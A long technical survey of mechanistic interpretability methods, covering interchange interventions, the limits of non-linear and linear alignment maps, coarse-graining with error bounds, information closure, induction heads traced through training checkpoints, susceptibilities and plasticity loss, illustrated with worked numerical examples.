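Suppose a network adds three numbers. The proposed account is that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c, and the analyst thinks that a certain group of neurons holds S. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), where S is 9, and record the group's activations.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones.
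4. Compare the output with the account's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

The operation is the same as patching from another input, except that the simpler description now predicts the result of each swap. *Causal Abstraction*, a 2023 paper that sets out the general theory, calls this operation an interchange intervention.

A wrong answer can be informative. If the output stays at 6, the later layers don't use what the swap changed in the group. An output of 15 suggests that the group also carries c, or the finished answer. An output of 9 suggests that it carries only a or only b, since swapping either one adds 3.

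The answer of 12 is only weak evidence that the group holds a + b. If the network computed b + c first and the group held that sum, the swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. Each number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so swapping in the sum of any two adds 6 to the output. With (4, 7, 13) as the source, the swap would give 14 if the group holds a + b, 21 if it holds b + c, and 19 if it holds a + c. According to *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), the theory does not specify which interventions to test, so analysts have to choose input pairs for which the rival accounts predict different outputs.

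### Interchange intervention accuracy

Perfect agreement is unlikely in networks trained on complex tasks, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) acknowledges. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the simpler description give the same output. If the outputs match on 940 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 94%.

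Interchange intervention accuracy can differ from accuracy on the task. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network with two true-or-false inputs that gives the correct answer for all four combinations. The proposed account has two intermediate variables, so four bases and four sources give 32 possible swaps. The network's output differs from the account's on six of them, for an interchange intervention accuracy of 26/32, or 81.25%. The network therefore gets every answer right without following the proposed steps. The paper also trains networks with such swaps, adjusting them until their outputs after a swap match the account's.

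A high score can also be misleading if many of the swaps are too easy. Suppose the account has a yes-or-no variable and the analyst pairs inputs at random, with each value equally common. In half of the pairs, the base and the source have the same value, so the account predicts no change. A group of neurons that has no effect on the output would pass all of those swaps and score at least 50%. Analysts should separately report the score for pairs with different values.

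### When no single neuron holds the variable

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable in the simpler description. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns a separate set of neurons to each variable.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small hand-built network for the hierarchical equality task. The task is to determine whether the first two of four objects are the same, whether the last two are the same, and whether those two answers match. One neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the first two objects are the same, and exactly one is positive if they differ, so the analyst can summarise the pair with one yes-or-no variable, which is "yes" when their activations are equal.

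Trained networks rarely have a separate set of neurons for each intermediate variable. Geiger and colleagues recount an earlier study in which researchers trained a network on the same task and found no such sets. The researchers did find the variables once they rotated the activation space of a layer, so that each variable corresponded to directions across several neurons.

The sum can show why a rotation helps. Suppose one neuron's activation is 2S − c, another's is S + 2c, and later layers combine them to give S + c.

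| State | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with S = 3 and c = 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Source, with S = 9 and c = 6 | 12 | 21 | 15 |
| Base with only the first neuron swapped | 12 | 9 | 7.8 |
| Base with only the second neuron swapped | 3 | 21 | 13.2 |
| Base with only S swapped | 15 | 15 | 12 |

Neither neuron passes the test, but a direction that combines them does. Researchers find such directions with distributed alignment search, which starts with an arbitrary rotation and adjusts it by gradient descent until swaps along the chosen directions produce the outputs the account predicts. They then measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs they did not use for the search. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this method to Alpaca, a large language model.

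### Unrestricted maps fit almost anything

A rotation is a very limited kind of map. Some networks may store variables in curved or more complicated ways, which would be a reason to allow more flexible maps. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, then under fairly weak assumptions an analyst can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task, which makes the test uninformative.

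The two most important assumptions are that, in every layer, different inputs produce different activations and each possible output is produced by some set of activations. The theorem also requires a countable set of possible inputs and a network with enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

When a network adds a, b and c, each input produces its own activations, so a flexible map can work like a lookup table. It labels the activations for (1, 2, 3) as "S = 3, c = 3", where S stands for a + b. When the analyst asks for S = 9 with c = 3, the map supplies activations that the later layers turn into 12. The swap succeeds even if the network never computes a + b, because the map has done that addition.

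Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible, non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task.

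Flexible maps also hid differences between layers in how easily variables could be found. In a small network trained on a hierarchical equality task, the intermediate variables were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones when using rotations, but every layer scored almost perfectly with a non-linear map.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a related objection earlier. They argued that if almost any matching between physical states and program states is allowed, the claim that a system runs a program becomes trivial.

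### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

One reply is to allow only linear maps, including rotations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability during training, and came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained. Non-linear maps could score near 100% throughout training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say it does not let them formally justify preferring linear maps.

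Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, which supports this assumption. However, researchers have found clearly non-linear storage in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. An analyst who allows only linear maps would miss variables stored this way.

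Another reply is to require the map to work on new inputs. The theorem proves that a matching map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained their non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that questions about implementation are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction.

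The new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in the right way, because in the main experiments the maps worked on unseen test sentences even for random networks. For the sum, an analyst could fit the map on numbers up to 50, test it on larger ones, and also run the usual check on an untrained copy of the network.

### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

Even a linear map can find a variable that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a false grammar rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

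Suppose one number in a layer records the subject's gender, −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and no later layer uses it. A second number in the same layer controls the verb. The model writes "is" when this number is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so the second number is −0.5 for each, and the two states are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5).

The search may find a diagonal direction, along which both numbers rise together. A state's position on the diagonal depends on the sum of its two numbers, which is −1.5 for "the man" and 0.5 for "the woman". Copying the woman's position into the man's state raises the sum by 2, adding 1 to each number and giving (0, 0.5). The second number is now positive, so the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although it never does in this network.

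The researchers call the result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that linear maps can find such features under certain conditions, and rotations can under stricter ones.

They also found one in Llama-3.1-8B, for a variable that other researchers had considered plausible: whether there is a 1 to carry when adding two numbers. There is in 27 + 64 = 91, because the last digits add up to more than 9, but not in 18 + 11 = 29. Copying the carry variable from the second sum to the first should therefore turn 91 into 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama, but a search using a slightly more flexible linear map found a two-dimensional subspace where such swaps worked well.

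Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed this subspace. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average. With random digits, 45% of sums involve a carry from the last digits, so removing a variable the model relied on should have lowered accuracy much more. The researchers acknowledge that other components might have compensated, as in the earlier work on self-repair. The result is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not rely on this variable.

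Researchers disagree about how serious such cases are. Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in 2024, in which one of the joined directions has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a swap that uses such a direction isn't necessarily misleading. Still, an analyst who finds a variable through swaps should also ablate it. Swaps show that changing the variable can steer the network, while ablation tests whether the network normally depends on it.

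### Coarse-graining with an error budget

Interchange intervention accuracy is an average over the swaps someone tried, so even a high score can't rule out a rare failure. In February 2026, Greenspan and colleagues proposed a programme aimed at bounding the largest possible error instead.

This approach is modelled on renormalisation in physics. In a large grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, a physicist can replace each block of nine magnets with one larger magnet that points the way most of them do. The physicist then adjusts the strength of the interactions between the larger magnets so that the coarser grid still gives the right large-scale measurements. Physicists call quantities that grow in importance over many repetitions "relevant" and those that shrink "irrelevant".

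The analyst has to find a suitable notion of scale for a neural network, because it has no grid that shows which components are neighbours or which details are small. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several candidates, such as how much the activations vary along different directions, or the length of text over which a property stays the same. They warn that a tool's settings, such as the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, are not necessarily a natural scale for the network.

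A coarse-graining scheme takes four inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Features | the detailed variables to summarise | 4,096 directions in one layer's activations |
| Scale and cutoff | an order from coarse to fine, and where to stop | order the directions by how much activations vary along them, and keep the first 100 |
| Observable | the behaviour to preserve | the score for refusing a request minus the score for complying |
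| Error budget | the largest acceptable change | 0.1 |

The method should return a smaller set of features, a ranking of those features by their effect on the observable, and a bound on the influence of everything it discarded. The bound distinguishes this method from simply keeping the components that look important. Greenspan and colleagues see a similarity to causal abstraction, but want to add an explicit scale and a quantitative limit on the error.

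### Separation of scales

Separation of scales means that such a bound holds. The linear case is the easiest to prove.

Suppose the observable is a weighted sum of the 4,096 activations. The analyst keeps 100 directions and discards 3,996. The norm of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the weights on the discarded directions have a norm of 0.02. If a disturbance affects only those directions and has a norm of at most 5, then

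change in the observable ≤ 0.02 × 5 = 0.1

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and holds for every such disturbance, tested or not. The change reaches 0.1 only if the disturbance points exactly along the discarded weights. A disturbance of the same size in a random direction would typically change the observable by about 0.1/√3,996, or 0.0016. Tests with random disturbances would therefore typically produce errors about sixty times smaller than the worst case.

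The bound also depends on the limit of 5. A disturbance of size 50 could move the observable by 1, so the analyst needs a reason to believe that disturbances won't exceed 5.

The choice of scale also matters, because a scheme that orders directions by how much activations vary along them in ordinary text may discard a direction that has little variation but a large weight. If that weight is 10, a disturbance of size 5 along the direction would move the observable by 50. This problem would show up in the norm of the discarded weights but not in the amount of variation.

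### How a small change can alter the answer

A change of 0.1 in the observable may be harmless unless a later step compares the observable with a threshold. Suppose the model refuses a request when the observable is above 1, and one request gives a value of 1.04. A disturbance that lowers the value by 0.1 stays within the bound but brings it to 0.94, so the model complies.

The bound guarantees the answer only if the observable is more than 0.1 away from the threshold. If 3 of 100 requests are closer than that, the guarantee covers only the other 97. Lee and colleagues looked for failures near a classifier's decision boundary, where this kind of guarantee does not hold.

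Language models have such a threshold whenever the software picks the most likely token. If two tokens have equal scores and no others are likely, changing the difference between their scores by 0.1 moves their probabilities from 50% each to about 52.5% and 47.5%. The KL divergence is only about 0.001 nats, but the change determines which token the model writes, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

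Later layers can also enlarge a disturbance. If ten of them could each double it, a change of 0.1 could grow to 0.1 × 2¹⁰, or about 102, and the bound would be useless. The actual change would probably be much smaller, because reaching 102 would require every layer to amplify the same disturbance as much as possible. But to use a tighter bound, the analyst would have to prove that this cannot happen.

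### Ways that coarse-graining can fail

Greenspan and colleagues suggest several reasons why discarding the details might change the observable by more than the error budget. The scheme may order features along a scale that doesn't match how the network is organised, or the cutoff may be too coarse for the features involved. The analyst may also have misjudged how much detail the computation depends on.

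A harder case is what physicists call a dangerously irrelevant quantity, which shrinks as the description gets coarser but still affects large-scale behaviour. This can happen when a formula divides by the quantity. If the result is 1/u, lowering u from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the result from 50 to 100, and setting u to zero makes it undefined, so a scheme that discards everything small would fail here.

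Greenspan and colleagues expect to prove separation of scales first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They propose a toy model of renormalisation, probably trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy, and then a general tool for real models. Both remain future work. They warn that guarantees may weaken in realistic settings and that applying the tool to the largest models may take too much compute.

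Analysts can already test separation empirically by disturbing the discarded directions in a real network and measuring the observable. They can include disturbances chosen to do as much damage as possible. If any disturbance changes the observable by more than the budget allows, separation has failed. If none does, the result supports the coarse description but doesn't guarantee it, because an untested disturbance may have a larger effect.

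### Descriptions that predict their own future

A coarse description is more useful if someone can work with it without repeatedly checking the details. A programmer can predict c in c = a + b from the values of a and b, without knowing anything about the electrons in the processor. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives formal conditions for this kind of independence.

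Let X be a detailed process that changes over time, and let Z be a coarse summary of it. Z has information closure if its own past predicts its future as well as the past of X does:

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Suppose a system has four states, and Z records only whether it is in group A (states 1 and 2) or group B (states 3 and 4). From state 1 or 2, the system moves to group B with probability 0.1. From state 3 or 4, it moves to group A with probability 0.2. Knowing the exact state doesn't improve a forecast of the next group, so Z is closed. If the probability of moving from state 2 to group B were 0.4 instead, knowing the exact state would improve the forecast. An observer who knew only that the system was in A, and considered both states equally likely, would forecast a 0.25 probability of moving to B, when the true probability was either 0.1 or 0.4.

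Computational closure is a related condition that compares the ε-machines of the detailed process X and the coarse process Z. A process's ε-machine is the simplest model that predicts it as well as possible, in which two histories count as the same state if they lead to the same forecasts. Z is computationally closed if grouping the states of X's ε-machine gives Z's ε-machine. A researcher could then get the theory of Z by simplifying the theory of X.

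Rosas and colleagues prove that information closure is equivalent to causal closure, which means that all the distinctions that matter for Z's future are available at the level of Z. They also prove that information closure implies computational closure when Z at each moment depends only on X at that moment, though the reverse does not hold.

A delayed coin toss shows the difference between computational closure and information closure. At each step, a machine tosses a fair coin, stores the result without showing it, and displays the previous result. Let Z be the display and X the display together with the stored result. The display's past doesn't help predict its future, so Z's ε-machine has a single state. Merging all the states of X's ε-machine gives the same single-state machine, so Z has computational closure. But the stored result determines the next display. The past of X therefore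 provides 1 bit of information about the future of Z that the past of Z doesn't, so Z lacks information closure.

A summary can be closed, meaning that its current value is enough to predict its future values, without being useful. For example, a summary that always equals 1 predicts its own future perfectly but contains no information about the system. An analyst therefore has to check that the summary also predicts the behaviour of interest.

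For a language model, each new token could count as one step in time. Suppose Z records only whether the current text is in English or French. After the words "She answered in French:", the text is still in English, but the model's activations probably indicate that French comes next. Z would then lack information closure, and the analyst would have to add a variable for the expected language. In a conversation, the user also writes some of the later text, which no record of the network's activations can fully determine.

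Rosas and colleagues' case studies include spin models, random walks on networks and neural models of memory. Applying closure to large language models would go beyond these cases. Rosas also co-wrote the renormalisation agenda, which lists closure among the questions for future work.

### Theorems, toy models and proposals

The evidence for these methods ranges from mathematical proof to plans for research:

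| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| With unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it | Theorem under stated assumptions, with supporting experiments on models of up to 410 million parameters |
| Linear maps can join unrelated directions | Theorem under stated conditions, with examples in Pythia-1b and Llama-3.1-8B |
| A rotation can reveal an algorithm's intermediate variables | Shown by experiment in a small network trained on hierarchical equality |
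| The norm of the discarded weights limits the error | Theorem for a linear observable and disturbances of limited size |
| Separation of scales holds in non-linear networks | Expected first in toy models, and a proposal for large ones |
| Information closure is equivalent to causal closure | Theorem, though conclusions about interventions require a fully observed system |
| Large language models have useful closed descriptions | Open question |

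## Linking components to behaviour through training history

Most of the tests described so far examine a network after training has finished. Training history provides another kind of evidence, because components and behaviour both change along the way, and some of their changes coincide. The method has four steps:

1. Save copies of the network, or checkpoints, throughout training.
2. Measure the components and the behaviour of interest at each checkpoint.
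3. Look for components that change when the behaviour changes.
4. Intervene on those components, either in a saved copy or in a new training run, to test whether they produce the behaviour.

Pythia-1B has 154 public checkpoints, at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. An analyst who sees a change between the checkpoints at steps 5,000 and 6,000 cannot tell whether it took ten steps or a thousand. Researchers also use checkpoints to study how weight spectra change and how networks lose the ability to learn, which later sections cover.

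### Induction heads

The best-known use of this method is by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head is an attention head that continues a sequence the text has already contained. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the current token is again "Mrs". If each word is one token, the process is as follows:

1. A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, adds information to each position about the token before it. The position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came before.
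2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to positions that follow an earlier "Mrs", and so to "Dursley".
3. The induction head raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues use repeated sequences of random tokens to identify induction heads. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's score.

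"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compares induction heads with in-context learning, the ability to predict better by using earlier text. The in-context learning score is the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. If the loss is 2.6 nats at the 500th token and 3.0 at the 50th, the score is −0.4. The model then gives the correct token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at the later position, measured by geometric mean.

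In models with more than one layer, the size of this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. During the same period, induction heads formed and the loss curve had a visible bump. Predictions of repeated text improved, but the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage that had already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice became harder to predict, as one would expect if the model had begun to rely on induction.

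Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a head could match on a mixture of each token and the one before it. One-layer models normally can't form induction heads, because the mechanism needs two heads in sequence, but with this change they developed in-context learning. Deeper models developed it earlier than before. The researchers also ablated heads in small models. In those without MLPs, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

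They had no ablations for their largest models, which had up to about 13 billion parameters, and rated their evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, from correlation and known mechanisms |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, from correlation |

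The large models also had only about 15 checkpoints, so a coincidence in time was less surprising. The score stayed near −0.4 for the rest of training, but this doesn't show that the mechanism stayed the same. If the two losses later fall from 3.0 and 2.6 to 2.5 and 2.1, the score is still −0.4, although something has improved both predictions.

### A revision from larger models

In-context learning also commonly means the ability to do a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that this ability depends mainly on other heads.

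These other heads are function vector heads, or FV heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. To find them, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples, so that a prompt about opposites might pair "hot" with "short". They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts for the same task. A head gets a high score if the replacement makes the right answer more likely.

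The researchers compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by FV score. In seven models the two sets did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But FV heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the FV score. Removing the strongest induction heads could therefore also remove some of the heads that encode the task.

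To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of FV heads, then did the reverse. They used mean ablation on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing the induction heads had about the same small effect on accuracy as removing random heads, while removing the FV heads reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

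The older result depended partly on the measure. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens as their measure, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. Induction heads can therefore help a model use earlier text without being the main reason it can learn a task from examples.

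### What timing can and cannot show

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Accuracy on the example-based tasks began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared. An analyst who relied on this timing would have credited induction heads with an ability that depends mostly on FV heads in the larger models once training is complete.

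If FV heads were absent before step 16,000, they can't have caused the first rise in accuracy. They could have taken over later, and accuracy did continue to improve. Ablating each kind of head separately at an early checkpoint, such as step 4,000, would show which ones the early ability depended on.

Coincidences in timing are also common. A model with 1,024 heads and 154 checkpoints has 153 intervals in which a head could change most. If each head's largest change fell in a random interval, about seven heads would change most in the same interval as the behaviour, even if none of them were involved in it. In practice, changes tend to cluster early in training, which makes accidental matches even more likely.

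The component and the behaviour may also share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point in training to combine heads from different layers, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that use earlier text.

A component might also help a network learn something that it can later do without that component. Yin and Steinhardt found that many FV heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction helps networks learn the more complex FV mechanism. Ablating components of a trained network can't test this, because the learning has already happened.

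An intervention during training can test whether a behaviour depends on a particular component. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained without any loss from tokens that induction could predict, which removed much of the training pressure to copy. The models developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and the usual sudden change did not occur. They could still learn tasks from examples when the answers were not in the prompt. This ability therefore does not require strong induction heads, although the weaker ones that remained may have helped.

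Another possible intervention is to change when induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling a long context would roughly quadruple that time. A behaviour that depends on induction heads should be delayed too, though a longer context could also affect it in other ways.

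### Jumps that come from the metric

Before looking for a component that explains a sudden change in behaviour, an analyst should check that the behaviour really changed suddenly. Suppose a task requires an answer of 20 tokens and counts it as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the success rate is the accuracy per token raised to the power of 20:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct |
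|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 1.00 | 100% |

Per-token accuracy rises by five percentage points from each row to the next, but the success rate rises by 3 points at first and by 64 at the end. The steady improvement therefore looks like a late jump, and an analyst could waste time searching for a component that formed just before the jump.

In practice, errors on different tokens are rarely independent. In the extreme case where each answer is entirely right or entirely wrong, the success rate equals the accuracy per token and the scoring rule creates no jump. Measuring both the success rate and the accuracy per token will show how much of a jump comes from the scoring rule.

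The same arithmetic applies to the three-digit addition test mentioned earlier, where models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, these scores would correspond to accuracies per digit of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The score for whole answers rose by about 6 points per doubling of the parameter count between the first two models, and by about 19 between the last two. The implied accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points per doubling and then by about 13, so its growth did not speed up.

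All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the change that Olsson and colleagues found, because they measured it in loss, which falls whenever the correct token's probability rises, even slightly.

### Susceptibilities

Induction heads were easy to look for because researchers already had a test for them. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, propose a way to find structure without choosing such a test. They measure a component's susceptibility, which is how it would respond to a slight shift in the data distribution. For example, the new data might be 99% the original mixture and 1% extra computer code:

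new distribution = (1 − h) × original + h × code, with h = 0.01

The method measures a component's susceptibility without retraining the network. It uses a distribution of networks whose weights differ slightly from the trained ones, in which versions with lower loss are more common. For each component, it varies only that component's weights and records how much the overall loss rises. If the data shifted towards code by a small amount h, versions that predict code badly would become rarer, and the average rise in loss for that component might change. The susceptibility is proportional to the rate of this change as h increases from zero.

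A theorem allows them to calculate it from the original cloud. For a single token in its context,

susceptibility = −covariance(rise in overall loss, rise in the token's loss − rise in overall loss)

The covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together. Suppose the cloud contains just three versions of one head:

| Version | Rise in overall loss | Rise in loss on a repeated "Dursley" | Rise in loss on a first "Potter" |
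|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly altered | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| More altered | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

For "Dursley", the token's loss rises by 0, 0.4 and 0.8 more than the overall loss. The covariance is 0.027, so the susceptibility is −0.027. Damage to the head makes "Dursley" harder to predict, which suggests the head promotes it. For "Potter", the susceptibility is +0.027, which suggests the head suppresses it. Baker and colleagues call the first case expression and the second suppression.

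A component's susceptibility approximates how fast its local learning coefficient would change as the data shift. The local learning coefficient measures how tightly the data constrain a network's weights. As ε approaches zero, the volume of nearby weight settings that raise the loss by less than ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. Suppose changing two weights by u and v raises the loss by u² + v². The settings that raise the loss by less than ε form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss rises only by u², the second weight does not affect it, so the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½.

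### Grouping the responses

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLPs. For each layer, they made a table with a row for each token in its context and a column for each head. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of columns that accounts for the most variation, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

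The first combination accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. All heads responded in much the same way, with opposite signs for the starts and ends of words. The second combination separated the induction circuit from the other heads. It had positive values for two previous-token heads, a head that attends to the current token, and two induction heads, and negative values for the other 11. The same split appeared in all four training runs, which started from different random seeds.

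The result is encouraging because the calculation used no information about which heads belonged to the circuit. But this combination accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, and the researchers recognised it because earlier work had already identified the heads. In an unfamiliar network, an analyst might discard such a small pattern as noise. Susceptibilities also correlated very little with the change in loss after ablation. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that susceptibilities provide new information, but it also means they can't replace ablation.

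Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the same model through training. They used UMAP to plot each token by its susceptibilities for all 16 heads. UMAP draws points with many coordinates in two or three dimensions, keeping neighbours together as far as possible. They compared four checkpoints, at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900.

Tokens that continue a repeated sequence were still mixed with other tokens at step 9,000 but had clearly separated from them by step 17,500. Other measurements of the same circuit show a more gradual change. Its induction heads developed most of their ability to match repeated sequences between about steps 8,500 and 17,500, but the connection from the previous-token heads had been strengthening since around step 2,000. The step at which a component "forms" therefore depends on what the analyst measures.

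In the plots, space tokens that follow other spaces also formed a separate "spacing fin", which nobody had been looking for. The tokens were arranged roughly by how many spaces came before them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model counts spaces, but they have not identified the mechanism. The tokeniser often makes each space its own token, which probably contributes to the pattern. UMAP can also distort distances, although the fin remained separate at step 9,000 when the researchers changed one of UMAP's main settings.

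Researchers have since used susceptibilities to intervene during training. *Patterning* (2026) reports that reweighting a small language model's training text according to the combination associated with the induction circuit made the circuit form earlier or later. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that this part of the data drives the circuit's formation, but a test of in-context learning would also need to measure that behaviour.

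### Larger models

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used Pythia-14M to calculate susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context. They linked tokens with similar susceptibilities, searched the resulting graph for sets with few links to the rest, and found 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those used to format text, while words such as "will", "must" and "should" shared a cluster. About half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a related model with 70 million parameters.

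The clusters found in Pythia-14M were still more closely linked than random sets in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when Gordon and colleagues searched the larger models directly, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. A larger model probably responds to more patterns, so the decline may reflect the difficulty of estimating susceptibilities for so many weights. The researchers note that nobody has yet demonstrated the method on the largest current models.

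Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested whether such measurements agree with ablations. They used all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B and a task in which the model must close nested brackets with the right type. For each of the 144 attention heads and MLPs, they measured at every checkpoint how quickly the model's predictions changed when they altered that component's weights. They also ablated each component.

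Changes in this sensitivity tended to coincide with changes in the effect of ablation, with a median correlation of 0.51 after controlling for overall loss, weight size and training step. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when the researchers compared each component's sensitivity with the typical ablation effect across all components rather than its own. The measurement therefore mostly shows when components in general become more important, and is much less useful for identifying which one is responsible.

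Another measurement, how much the predictions change when a component's output becomes slightly larger or smaller, was specific to each component. Its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the component's own ablation effect, and only 0.12 with the typical ablation effect. This is less surprising, because shrinking a component's output is a mild form of ablation.

Ji and colleagues also found that the usual procedure for generating the cloud of altered networks moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the cloud no longer described the original network. Susceptibility estimates use the same kind of procedure, so analysts should check that the altered networks still make nearly the same predictions as the original.

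## Looking for damage and fragility in components and groups

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of structural health for neural networks. A workable definition covers signs in the weights or activations that predict whether a network will keep performing well, keep learning from new data, or tolerate damage. A network can do well on one of these and badly on another. A chatbot that will never be trained again doesn't need to keep learning, but its answers might still depend on a single weight.

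Weights or activations can look odd without the network being damaged. A sign is useful only if it predicts one of the three outcomes in networks other than those where researchers first noticed it, preferably early enough to act on.

### Loss of plasticity

A network loses plasticity when it becomes worse at learning from new data. This differs from forgetting, because the network may still remember everything it learned earlier. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) traces the finding back more than twenty years. Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on changing versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The networks lost plasticity after long training, and smaller ones lost it sooner.

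Several changes inside a network often accompany the loss. The simplest is a growing number of inactive units. If a ReLU neuron's summed input is negative for every example, its activation and the gradient for its weights are always zero. Training then can't adjust those weights, so the neuron usually stays inactive, leaving the network with fewer working neurons.

Weights also tend to grow during training, which can slow learning in networks with normalisation. If all of a layer's weights double and a normalisation step then divides the result by its size, the output stays the same but the gradient halves, as *SingularClip* (2026) explains. Plain gradient descent then takes steps half as large on weights twice as large, so the proportional change per step is a quarter of what it was. With Adam, a common training method that rescales gradients, the proportional change would be half of what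 it was.

### Effective rank

Another common change is a fall in effective rank, which measures how many directions a layer's activations really use. To calculate it, an analyst puts the activations in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. The table's singular values measure how far the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and

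effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This is the exponential of the shares' entropy. The ordinary rank only counts the singular values that aren't zero, so it can miss a large change:

| Singular values | Ordinary rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 4 | about 1.2 |

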